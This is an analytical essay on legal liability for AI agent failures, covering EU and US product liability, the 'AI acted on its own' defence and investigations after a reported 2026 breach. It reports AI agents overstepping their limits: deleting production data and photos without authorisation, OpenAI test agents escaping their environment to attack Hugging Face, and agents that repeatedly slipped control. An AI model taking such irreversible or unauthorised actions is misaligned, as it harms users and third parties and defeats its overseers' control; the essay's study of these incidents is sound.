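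CAST is also difficult to apply to agents, because analysts need to know what each controller believed. Leveson notes that investigators at Moerdijk could have asked the plant's designers why they made their decisions. In ordinary software, the controller's beliefs, or process model, may be stored in variables that an engineer can read. A language model has no such variables, and neither its later explanations nor its earlier written reasoning is a reliable substitute.

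### What justifies stopping

The Tempe inquiry could have gone further. The median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, next to signs telling pedestrians not to cross there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. The NTSB described the bricks but didn't list them as a contributing factor. It had some reason to leave them out, because investigators couldn't establish how Herzberg reached the median. But they could have asked who approved the bricks, or why Arizona wanted test cars on its roads, and each answer would have led to another question.

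Dekker (2017) says in *The Field Guide*, a handbook on investigating human error, that there is no root or primary cause. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* has sections on how subjective it is to choose the events in a causal chain and the conditions that connect them. If they are right, a company can make its own part look small by widening the boundary, or leave its part out by narrowing it, without writing anything false.

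By 1999, Reason had come to worry that investigators might be looking too far from the accident for its causes. In an essay that year, he argued that remote factors are common to many organisations that never have the accident, and that the managers who read the report usually can't change them. "Inadequate safety culture" is open to this objection, since the phrase could also describe many companies that haven't had a fatal crash. The NTSB largely answered the objection by naming what was missing at Uber, such as a safety plan and regular checks on operators.

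A longer list of causes isn't necessarily better. According to MIT, a 2024 CAST study of a laboratory testing error produced dozens of recommendations, on top of the changes already made after the first investigation. Somebody has to decide which to carry out. Leveson reports that an expert team using an older method on a fertiliser plant proposed 436 actions and still missed a requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

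An investigator who wants to prevent further accidents can reasonably stop when the next step back would turn up no reliable evidence, or no feasible change that would probably have mattered. Stopping at Vasquez fails this test, because the next step leads to the Volvo's automatic braking, which Uber could have left switched on if it had done the engineering first. Stopping at Arizona's approval process is easier to defend, since the causes beyond it are vaguer and the remedies less certain. Crane's list of failures at PocketOS also fails the test, because it leaves out a token that his own company could have deleted or kept elsewhere.

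The answer still depends on who "someone" is. Uber couldn't rewrite Arizona's rules, and PocketOS can't retrain Claude. A company's post-mortem may therefore stop at what the company controls, provided it names the outside party that would have to act next. Crane named Railway, and Railway named customers who store powerful tokens.

This test is no use for deciding who should pay compensation. It identifies people who could make a useful change, and some of them may have done nothing wrong, such as the contractor who wrote the photo company's delete function. The boundary also depends on each investigator's aims, but a firm that may have to pay needs to know beforehand which parts it will be liable for.

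## European product liability: parts within the manufacturer's control

European product liability law settles part of that question in advance. Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer that tested its product thoroughly may still have to pay. But a claim fails if the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, even if it caused harm.

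The old rules date from 1985 and left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces them for products first supplied, or first put to commercial use, in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old rules continued only for products supplied before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

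An agent launched earlier stays under the old rules until someone substantially modifies it, when the law treats it as newly supplied. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee and changes or increases the danger. Replacing an agent's model with a much more capable one could meet that test, but an ordinary bug fix would not.

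Directives take effect through national laws, and at least four member states had passed theirs by early December 2026. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so by the summer, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German parliament followed in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Other states will be late. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026), and Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and would have to use the old national law.

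### A family's photo archive

In a hypothetical case, the Lindners, a family in Leipzig, subscribe in January 2027 to a newly launched household agent from a company in Munich, the agent maker. The agent maker's app contains the harness, which calls a model that an American company runs on its own servers. A tool, the connector, links the app to a separate cloud service where the family keeps 31,000 photographs.

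In April Ms Lindner asks the agent to remove duplicates. The model's output treats files with the same name as duplicates, but cameras reuse names such as IMG_0001. The harness starts the deletion without showing her a list. The connector then uses the cloud service's permanent-deletion command, although the service also has a recycle bin. The service carries out the command, which deletes 22,000 different pictures.

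Article 4 of the directive defines a product as any movable thing, including software. Under the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide courts in reading the articles, software counts as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The app is therefore a product and the agent maker is its manufacturer, even if most of the code runs in a data centre.

A component is any item, tangible or intangible, that is part of a product or connected to it. Components include related services, which are digital services the product needs to perform one of its functions. The recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. The directive does not cover services as such. It also excludes internet access, because no manufacturer controls it.

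The agent's manufacturer is liable for a defective component only if integrating or connecting that component was within the manufacturer's control. It was if the manufacturer did this itself, or authorised or consented to someone else doing it. A manufacturer also keeps control of its product for as long as it can supply updates.

Suppose first that the agent maker wrote the connector and advertises the app as a way to tidy pictures in this particular archive. The connector is a component the agent maker integrated itself. The archive is probably a related service, since the app can't perform the advertised function without it. The agent maker could object that the app works with several archives and doesn't depend on any one of them. That objection is weaker if the maker presents this archive as part of the product, which the recitals treat as a form of consent.

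Now suppose the app merely accepts any connector written to a common standard. The Lindners find one online and paste its address into the settings. Under recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection just by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting a component. The agent maker's liability then doesn't extend to the connector or the archive.

| Part | Agent maker supplied the connection | The Lindners made the connection |
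|---|---|---|
| Harness (the app) | The product | The product |
| Model | Probably a component | Probably a component, since the agent maker still chose it |
| Connector | A component | An outsider; a separate product if a business supplied it |
| Cloud service | Probably a related service, and so a component | An outsider; its software may be a separate product |

In the second case, the family can still claim against the connector's maker if the connector is a product. If a hobbyist gave it away as open-source software, the directive doesn't apply to it, so nobody is liable for its defects. In the first case, an agent maker that built the hobbyist's code into its app would be liable for defects in that code.

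Many real arrangements lie between these two. For example, an agent maker might run a directory of connectors that other firms wrote, and check each one before listing it. Listing a connector looks like recommending it, which doesn't count as consent, but approving it looks like authorisation. The agent maker would therefore take on more liability by checking connectors than by letting users install anything. A court might reduce this perverse incentive not to check by finding that an app which accepts unchecked connectors is itself unsafe.

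### Whether the app was defective

The agent maker can still be liable even if the Lindners chose the connector. The maker's control matters when the defect is in another firm's part, but the family can also argue that the app itself was defective.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what Ms Lindner herself hoped for. Among other things, a court has to consider how people will foreseeably use the product, how its ability to keep learning affects it, and how it may be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it. Because of the last factor, some third-party products can matter to whether the app is defective. If an app invites users to connect their archives, its maker can foresee that some connectors will delete files permanently.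 The Lindners would say that a safe app asks before it deletes 22,000 files, even if someone else wrote the connector.

A warning in the terms of use that "the agent may make mistakes" wouldn't be enough, because under the recitals warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The family also wouldn't win just by showing that the agent maker added a confirmation screen in May, because a later improvement doesn't in itself prove that the earlier version was defective. A company can therefore make a repair like Railway's 48-hour delay without admitting that the earlier version was defective.

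Error rates are harder to deal with because the directive sets no acceptable rate, and an agent that deletes the wrong files once in a million tasks may be more careful than most people. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. Read literally, that would cover almost every harmful output. But recitals can't replace the test in Article 7, and a court could still decide that people aren't entitled to expect an agent that never errs. The Lindners have an easier case against the design choice to omit a confirmation step, because that step would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent's error rate.

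A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product, but not if the defect lies in software, a related service or an update within its control. If the American company replaced the model in March, and the agent maker had authorised such replacements, the agent maker couldn't defend itself by arguing that the app was safe in January.

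### The model supplier

Whether the American company is also liable depends on whether a model accessed through an API counts as a component. The directive doesn't mention models, and no court has yet heard a case under the new rules.

The definitions favour the Lindners. Software that a customer reaches through a network counts as a product, and a component can be intangible. If a court hesitated to call the model software, it could call the model a related service, because the app could do nothing without it. Either way the model would be a component, and the agent maker integrated it deliberately. The purpose of the rules also favours the Lindners, since recital 36 is meant to allow claims against any manufacturer in the production process whose part is defective.

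The supplier has three arguments against this:

- The recitals name "AI system providers" as manufacturers. That phrase comes from the EU's AI Act, which regulates models separately from systems, so leaving out model providers may have been deliberate.
- Information isn't a product. A supplier could say that it sells text, which the agent maker chooses to act on.
- Services as such are outside the directive, and Article 8, which lists the liable parties, doesn't name providers of related services, although another definition does mention them.

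The first argument is weak because the recital covers any "developer or producer of software" and gives AI system providers as an example. The second is stronger, but the recital's examples of information are media files, e-books and bare source code, which a person still has to read or run. The model's output in April was a command for software to execute, and the customer was paying for the system that produced it. The third can be answered from the definitions, because a related service is a component and Article 8 covers the manufacturers of components. It is still odd to speak of manufacturing a service, as a supplier's lawyers will presumably point out. On balance, a court should treat the model as a component.

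That wouldn't make the supplier liable for every bad output. The Lindners would have to show that the model was defective and that it made the app defective. What people may expect of a general-purpose model is uncertain, because the supplier doesn't know whether a customer will use it to delete photographs or to write birthday cards. The supplier also has a defence under Article 11 if it can prove that the app's defectiveness was due to the app's design or to instructions the agent maker gave the supplier. It would point to the missing confirmation step, and perhaps to Wang and colleagues' finding that the set-up mattered more than the model, though a pattern across many incidents doesn't decide a particular case. The defence would look much weaker if the supplier's records showed that training had rewarded the model for deleting files without checking.

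A supplier might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This "development risk" defence looks difficult to establish here, because developers already know that models produce wrong commands, even if they can't predict which ones. Reed Smith note that Finland plans to keep excluding the defence altogether.

### One claim against several firms

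If the agent maker and the model supplier are both liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, so the Lindners can recover the whole amount from either. The firm that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. The family doesn't have to work out whether the model or the harness contributed more, because the dispute over that is between the companies, which have the logs.

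Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce the liability of a firm whose defective product contributed to the damage. If the Lindners installed a hobbyist's defective connector and the app was defective too, the agent maker owes the full amount, even though it may have nobody to recover from. But the family's own carelessness can reduce the award. The recitals give the example of someone who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage, and a court might treat Ms Lindner similarly if she had switched off a confirmation prompt.

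Companies can use contracts to shift the cost between them, but not to limit what the family receives. An agent maker may agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software firm, such as one that sells a connector. Article 12 protects such an agreement, but Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported in June that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government said ordinary contract law already made it unnecessary.

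If the agent maker were also American, the Lindners could claim against whoever imported the app into the EU or against the maker's authorised representative there. If they couldn't identify anyone in the EU, they could ask a distributor to name such a firm or its own supplier, and the distributor would become liable if it didn't do so within a month. The same can apply to an online marketplace that makes the product look like its own.

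### Losses the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The rules largely exclude losses to businesses. PocketOS could not have used them to claim for its database, nor could Hugging Face after the breach.

The exclusion is stricter for data than for property. Property is excluded only if its owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, whereas data are excluded if anyone uses them professionally at all. Suppose Mr Lindner is an estate agent and keeps pictures of houses for work in the family archive. If the AI agent had ruined a laptop he uses for work and at home, he could claim for it, but he couldn't claim for the house pictures, even if he also kept them as mementoes. The family pictures stored beside them should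 still qualify, although a defendant might try to treat the archive as a single set of data.

The directive doesn't impose liability for pure economic loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination alone. A traveller who missed a flight because an AI agent cancelled the booking would probably have to rely on contract law or another national rule. Those claims remain available, and for many agent failures they will matter more than product liability.

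Even the Lindners may receive little. They can recover material losses such as the cost of restoring the files, but there may be no such loss if they have a backup or the cloud service restores the pictures for free. A weekend without the pictures, like PocketOS's wait for Railway, wouldn't normally cost a family any money. If the pictures are gone for good, the family's loss is mainly sentimental. The directive leaves compensation for such non-material losses to national law, and Germany's general rules mostly reserve it for injuries to a person. Even if the Lindners won every argument about components, they might recover only a data recovery firm's fee. They could claim even a small fee, because the directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* points out.

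### Proving the case

The family knows what it asked for and what disappeared, but the companies hold the evidence of what happened in between. Under Article 9, once the Lindners have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. A defendant may have to compile a new document from its records and present it in a form the other side can understand.

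This duty applies only to the defendant. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the Lindners might not get the model supplier's logs if they sue only the agent maker. They therefore have a reason to sue both, even if they expect the agent maker to pay.

Claimants have three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. But they need to act sooner, because the model supplier may delete its logs within weeks.

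The burden of proof formally stays with the claimant, but Article 10 eases it with presumptions that the defendant can rebut:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
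| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The second row includes products that lack a legally required logging function. It might therefore help a claimant when an agent maker failed to keep a required record, but not when it lawfully deleted one after a month.

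The Lindners would probably begin by arguing obvious malfunction. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and an agent that deletes 22,000 different pictures as duplicates seems comparable. The agent maker might answer that its software ran as designed and that "duplicates" was ambiguous. The family could then turn to the last row. They would still need to show that a defect was likely, but they wouldn't have to explain how the model works, or even how its complexity makes proof difficult.

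Jones Day report that Sweden sees the presumptions as a de facto reversal of the burden of proof, although recital 48 expressly states the aim of avoiding one. "Reversal" seems too strong, because the claimant must show likelihood for the last presumption and establish something first for the others. But the directive doesn't define "excessive difficulties", and Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may be easier to satisfy. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on these presumptions.

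A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose claims depend on fault. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have kept national negligence rules but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, in some cases before any lawsuit. They could also have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty led to the AI system's harmful output, if the claimant had shown that the defendant breached a duty of care meant to prevent the damage and the link was reasonably likely. For systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the link was excessively difficult to prove.

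The Lindners would have gained little from it, since a household photo agent is unlikely to be high-risk and strict liability already spares them from proving fault. It would have mattered more to claimants not covered by product liability. A European company in PocketOS's position, with no contract with the model supplier, could have used the presumption in a negligence claim if national law allowed it to recover that kind of loss, but it would still have had to prove the breach of duty first. People harmed by a company that merely used an agent could also have relied on the presumption, whereas the product rules are aimed mainly at makers and suppliers.

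### Combinations that nobody manufactured

All this assumes that there is a product with a manufacturer. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, object that "No party manufactures an agentic composition." They imagine an agent that combines several skills, or add-on capabilities, from different authors. Each skill has passed a safety review, but together they break the rules in a way no separate review could have caught. They conclude that the AI Liability Directive's "presumption of fault" can't apply when harm comes from components interacting. That directive was proposed but never adopted, and its main presumption concerned the link between fault and output. But the objection also applies to the Product Liability Directive, which did pass.

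The Lindners need only one defective product that caused the damage, and the app has a manufacturer. Nobody designed the particular chain of model output, connector and deletion command that erased their pictures, but the app is made to combine tools to carry out requests, so the chain was a foreseeable use of it. Article 7 already requires a court to consider the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with a product. If every skill was safe by itself, their developers may well escape liability, but the firm that sold the app for combining them would still have to show that people couldn't expect it to combine them more safely.

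The objection has more force when the agent finds a part by itself. Suppose the app had no connector for the archive, so the agent searched the internet for one and installed it. The agent maker didn't choose that connector and may never have heard of it. The definition of control covers connections that the manufacturer makes and those that a third party makes with its consent. An agent isn't a manufacturer, and it isn't a third party either, since it isn't a legal person. A court could say that a manufacturer which designs software to install connectors makes or authorises the connections, or that it has only made them technically possible. The first reading seems better, because the recital on technical possibility makes most sense where someone else decides whether to use it. Even if a court preferred the second reading, the family could argue that an app is defective if it installs unknown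 software and gives it access to private files.

Cases involving agents from two different manufacturers are harder still. If the Lindners' agent and the cloud service's agent each behaved reasonably but misread the other's messages, a court would have to judge each product separately. It might find that neither manufacturer could have foreseen the interaction and that both products were as safe as people could expect. The family would then get nothing under the directive, even though it had lost the same pictures.

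A company that assembles an agent for its own use can still count as its manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and commercial use counts as putting the product into service. If the case arose under these rules, the photo company that deleted 340 customers' accounts would probably be the manufacturer of its agent, even though it bought the model and hired a contractor to write the tool. Customers who had stored private pictures could claim against it.

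The objection is closest to the truth for people who build agents at home. If Ms Lindner had joined a free harness to a free connector herself, she would technically be the manufacturer, but she would not have put the agent on the market or used it commercially. She could claim against a commercial supplier of one of the parts, such as the model company, but she would have to prove that that part was defective. If the free harness was the only unsafe part, she would have no claim under the directive.

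## American liability law and the defence that the AI acted on its own

For a composite product, the test under the European directive is whether the maker of the finished product controlled the connection to a part, while the test under the American rule on parts is whether the maker of the part helped to design the finished product. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, much of it made by judges, so no single text sets out the rules. Many courts start from the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute sets out what it takes the law to be. The institute is a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, and its Restatements are not binding until a court adopts them.

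### The component parts rule

Under Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998, a component's supplier is liable if the component was defective in itself and the defect caused the harm. Even if the component itself was sound, the supplier is liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. In both cases, the company that sold the finished product is also liable for the product's defects.

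The rule protects suppliers of general-purpose parts. A valve maker can't review every machine its customers build, and the customers usually know more about those machines. According to the Restatement's comments, a supplier doesn't substantially participate just by making a part to the buyer's specification or giving technical advice about it. Helping the buyer redesign the product around the part does count as substantial participation.

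Suppose the Lindners lived in a state that follows section 5. The agent maker would be liable for an app that deletes 22,000 pictures without asking. The model supplier probably would not be liable if it had only sold access to its model on standard terms. It would face a much greater risk of liability if its engineers had spent a month adapting the model to photo archives and had recommended leaving out the confirmation screen. A supplier can therefore reduce its risk by staying out of its customers' design decisions, even where its advice would have made the designs safer.

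Distance doesn't help the supplier if the model itself is defective. Under the Restatement, a claimant who challenges a design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. For a model, the alternative might be different training. Wang and colleagues found that newer models avoided some older models' mistakes, which suggests that better training is possible. But a court would also ask whether the supplier could have trained the older model that way at the time of sale.

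### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court in Florida applied the idea to AI in 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after allegedly becoming obsessed with chatbots on Character A.I., an app for talking to invented characters. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with Google and others. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies argued that strict product liability didn't apply because the app is software, not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than ideas or expressions within it.

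That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because its design produces words. It should be easier to apply to agents, because a missing limit on `delete_accounts` is a feature of the design, and the model's command did not express an idea to anyone.

The judge rejected Google's objection that the complaint identified no Google part in the app and no substantial role in integrating one. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, she relied on allegations that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had given its developer access to technical infrastructure that the app needed to operate. Garcia also alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog. If these allegations were true, Google could be liable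 as the manufacturer of a component part.

Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable "for supplying the digital infrastructure". The ruling was narrower than that. Every company that sells a model through an API supplies infrastructure its customers need, but few built the customer's model in-house before the customer existed. Anthropic had no such relationship with PocketOS, and even its relationship with Anysphere would be comparable only if there were evidence of joint design work.

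The ruling also settled only whether the case could continue, so the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. Google told Law360 that it had no role in creating, designing or managing the app "or any component part of it". The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before anyone tested that denial at trial. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling, though they may find its reasoning persuasive.

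### Blaming the software

Google's denial pointed to another company. A bolder defendant might say that no company was responsible, because the AI had acted on its own.

The usual example is a Canadian case. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its rules required him to apply before flying. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

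Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* quotes the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, as writing that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". That looks like his summary of a weak argument, though later accounts often present it as the airline's own statement. He called it "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", so he did not need to decide which part of the chatbot had gone wrong.

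Moffatt binds no American court, but it helped to produce a California statute. California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), the analysis that state senators received before voting on the bill of that name, uses the case as its example of the defence. It also concedes that the defence had worked in no known case. California still passed the bill, which has been in the state's Civil Code since the start of 2026.

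The *California Code, Civil Code*, as published by FindLaw, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing in a civil action that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. This could describe a model alone or a whole agent, but the difference hardly matters here, since a firm that supplied either one has developed, modified or used AI.

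If one of PocketOS's customers sued in California over its lost bookings, the rule would bind Anthropic, Anysphere and PocketOS. It would not obviously bind Railway, whose API only carried out a command. Railway could argue that the agent caused the loss, but it would still have to explain why its API deleted production data without a delay.

Defendants keep every other defence and can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". The Senate added a clarification to this effect in September 2025. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that courts would read the bill as banning all evidence about an AI system. Their fear seems reasonable, because a company can hardly show that someone else's password setting caused the harm without describing what the agent did with the password.

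The comparative fault clause may matter more than the ban. California juries divide fault by percentage, and each defendant pays only its own percentage of losses such as pain and suffering. If a jury could assign 60% of the fault to "the AI", nobody would pay that share of those losses. Under the new rule, a defendant can presumably ask the jury to assign fault to another company, but not to the software.

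A company can't argue that its agent acted alone, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, and the old defence is most likely to return in this form. The two arguments differ little when a model's output varies from run to run. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) answer in *Law at the Speed of AI* that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. In their view, companies should already expect unauthorised, irreversible actions because of published incidents. If courts agree, the PocketOS deletion will weaken the defence for the next company whose agent erases a database. A model supplier might do better by arguing that it couldn't foresee how the agent was set up, for example with an administrator's token and no upper limit.

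*California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, published by Mondaq, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The rule is narrow because it creates no new claim and makes negligence no easier to prove than it was in 2025.

Some scholars would accept the comparison with a person but use it to hold the company liable. Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, under a doctrine called respondeat superior, so a company could be liable for its AI agent's wrongs in the same way. But the doctrine requires the employee to have committed a wrong, which means breaking a legal duty, and software has no legal duties. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* presents this as a reason to impose duties on AI agents directly. That seems needlessly indirect if the aim is only to make companies pay, because California's rule already treats the software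 as something the defendant built or used. "Agent" also has an ordinary legal meaning. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software, rather than the software itself, had acted as an employer's agent.

### Investigations and suits after the Hugging Face breach

In the breach of July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a third party. Product liability law fits the case badly because OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage, so officials have relied on broader laws against nuisances and unfair business practices.

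State attorneys general were the first to act. In a letter on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026), joined by fourteen other states, faulted OpenAI for not checking that its test environment was sealed off and asked it to stop such tests until it could show that it could control them. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California opened an investigation in September.

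The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, then opened an investigation. According to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), it plans to demand information and compel testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations, including METR, which had helped to examine the breach.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objecting to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" at a Reuters event on 25 September. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that where companies had claimed to have lost control of a system, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

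Ferguson's objection to blaming the tool is sound, but his account doesn't fit the two best-documented cases. Nobody told PocketOS's agent to delete a volume, and OpenAI's agents had instructions to solve test problems, not to attack Hugging Face. Treating the AI as a tool also means blaming whoever gave the instruction first. In the PocketOS case that was the customer, who would get little help from a rule meant to stop AI companies avoiding blame.

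His record suggests a more limited rule. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts Ferguson's argument that punishing a developer because others could misuse a general-purpose tool exceeded the agency's authority. The FTC has since cancelled the Rytr order. On Brinsa's reading, Ferguson would hold a provider liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to break the law. Under that rule, the FTC could pursue OpenAI, which was running the agents itself, but probably not Anthropic over PocketOS. Brinsa points out that none of this has the force of law yet.

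Hacking laws are also poorly suited to agents, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee, Zweifel-Keegan reports. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, requires that a person accessed a computer intentionally. OpenAI didn't intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, and the agents aren't persons. Banning the defence that the AI acted on its own wouldn't solve this, because the accuser would still have to prove intent.

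The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It describes models as "complex software that can power autonomous AI 'agents'". It says that in July agents "launched a cyberattack", but the next sentence calls this "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

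The complaint also relies on the agents' unpredictability. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The owner of a dog that bites has reason to keep it on a lead because they may not know whom it will bite next. Similarly, the model's disposition, which OpenAI could have used as an excuse, becomes part of the case against it. The complaint is also more cautious than some of OpenAI's critics about the weeks before the breach, alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs.

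One of the state's two claims, under the Unfair Competition Law, is partly about deception. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant monitoring but didn't provide them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd incidents. The court can judge a claim about broken promises by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it did, so it needn't decide where the AI system ends.

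The possible penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted a violation for every user who saw a misleading promise, the total could be enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

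The other claim is public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. It requires neither a sale nor a defective product, so it can cover a model in a laboratory. Courts disagree about whether to extend it beyond things like polluted rivers. A California appeal court upheld a nuisance claim against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. California's attorney general therefore has a more favourable precedent than he would elsewhere, but the danger from a future test is harder to show than the danger from lead paint already on walls.

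In its public reply, OpenAI doesn't blame the agents. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even if that is true, it is a weak defence, because American courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless. If OpenAI did argue in court that the agents had acted alone, the state could cite AB 316 to bar that defence. OpenAI might answer that the rule refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and that the plaintiff here is the People of California, not Hugging Face.

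In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Claimants would then no longer have to answer the argument that Character Technologies made about software. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced after the breach, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

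### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, would avoid most of the argument about which part failed by relying on strict liability. American law already applies it to some activities, such as blasting with dynamite, because they remain dangerous however careful everyone is. The injured person doesn't have to prove a defect. Porcaro argues that AI developers describe their own technology in much the same terms, saying that their models are getting better at breaking into systems and that the safeguards are bound to be imperfect.

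The company hosting a model and the party using it might then be jointly and severally liable. Hugging Face would not need to show that the package service was badly designed or that the advice of 27 June was unreasonable. The boundary between model and harness would matter only if the company that paid tried to recover part of the money from another.

The main legal difficulty, as Porcaro concedes, is that the category has traditionally covered risks of physical injury and property damage. A data breach usually causes neither, and American courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in tort. He thinks courts might extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack causes physical harm, or that state legislatures could do so.

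The strongest criticisms of OpenAI also weaken the proposal. The category is for risks that reasonable care can't remove. If Khlaaf is right that basic engineering would have prevented the breach, or California is right that the test environment was plainly flawed, this was ordinary negligence. Porcaro's case is stronger if the breach resulted from a disposition that nobody knows how to train away. Hugging Face could plead both theories and let the court choose, but an advocate who wants the law to treat AI like dynamite shouldn't also claim that the accident was easy to avoid.

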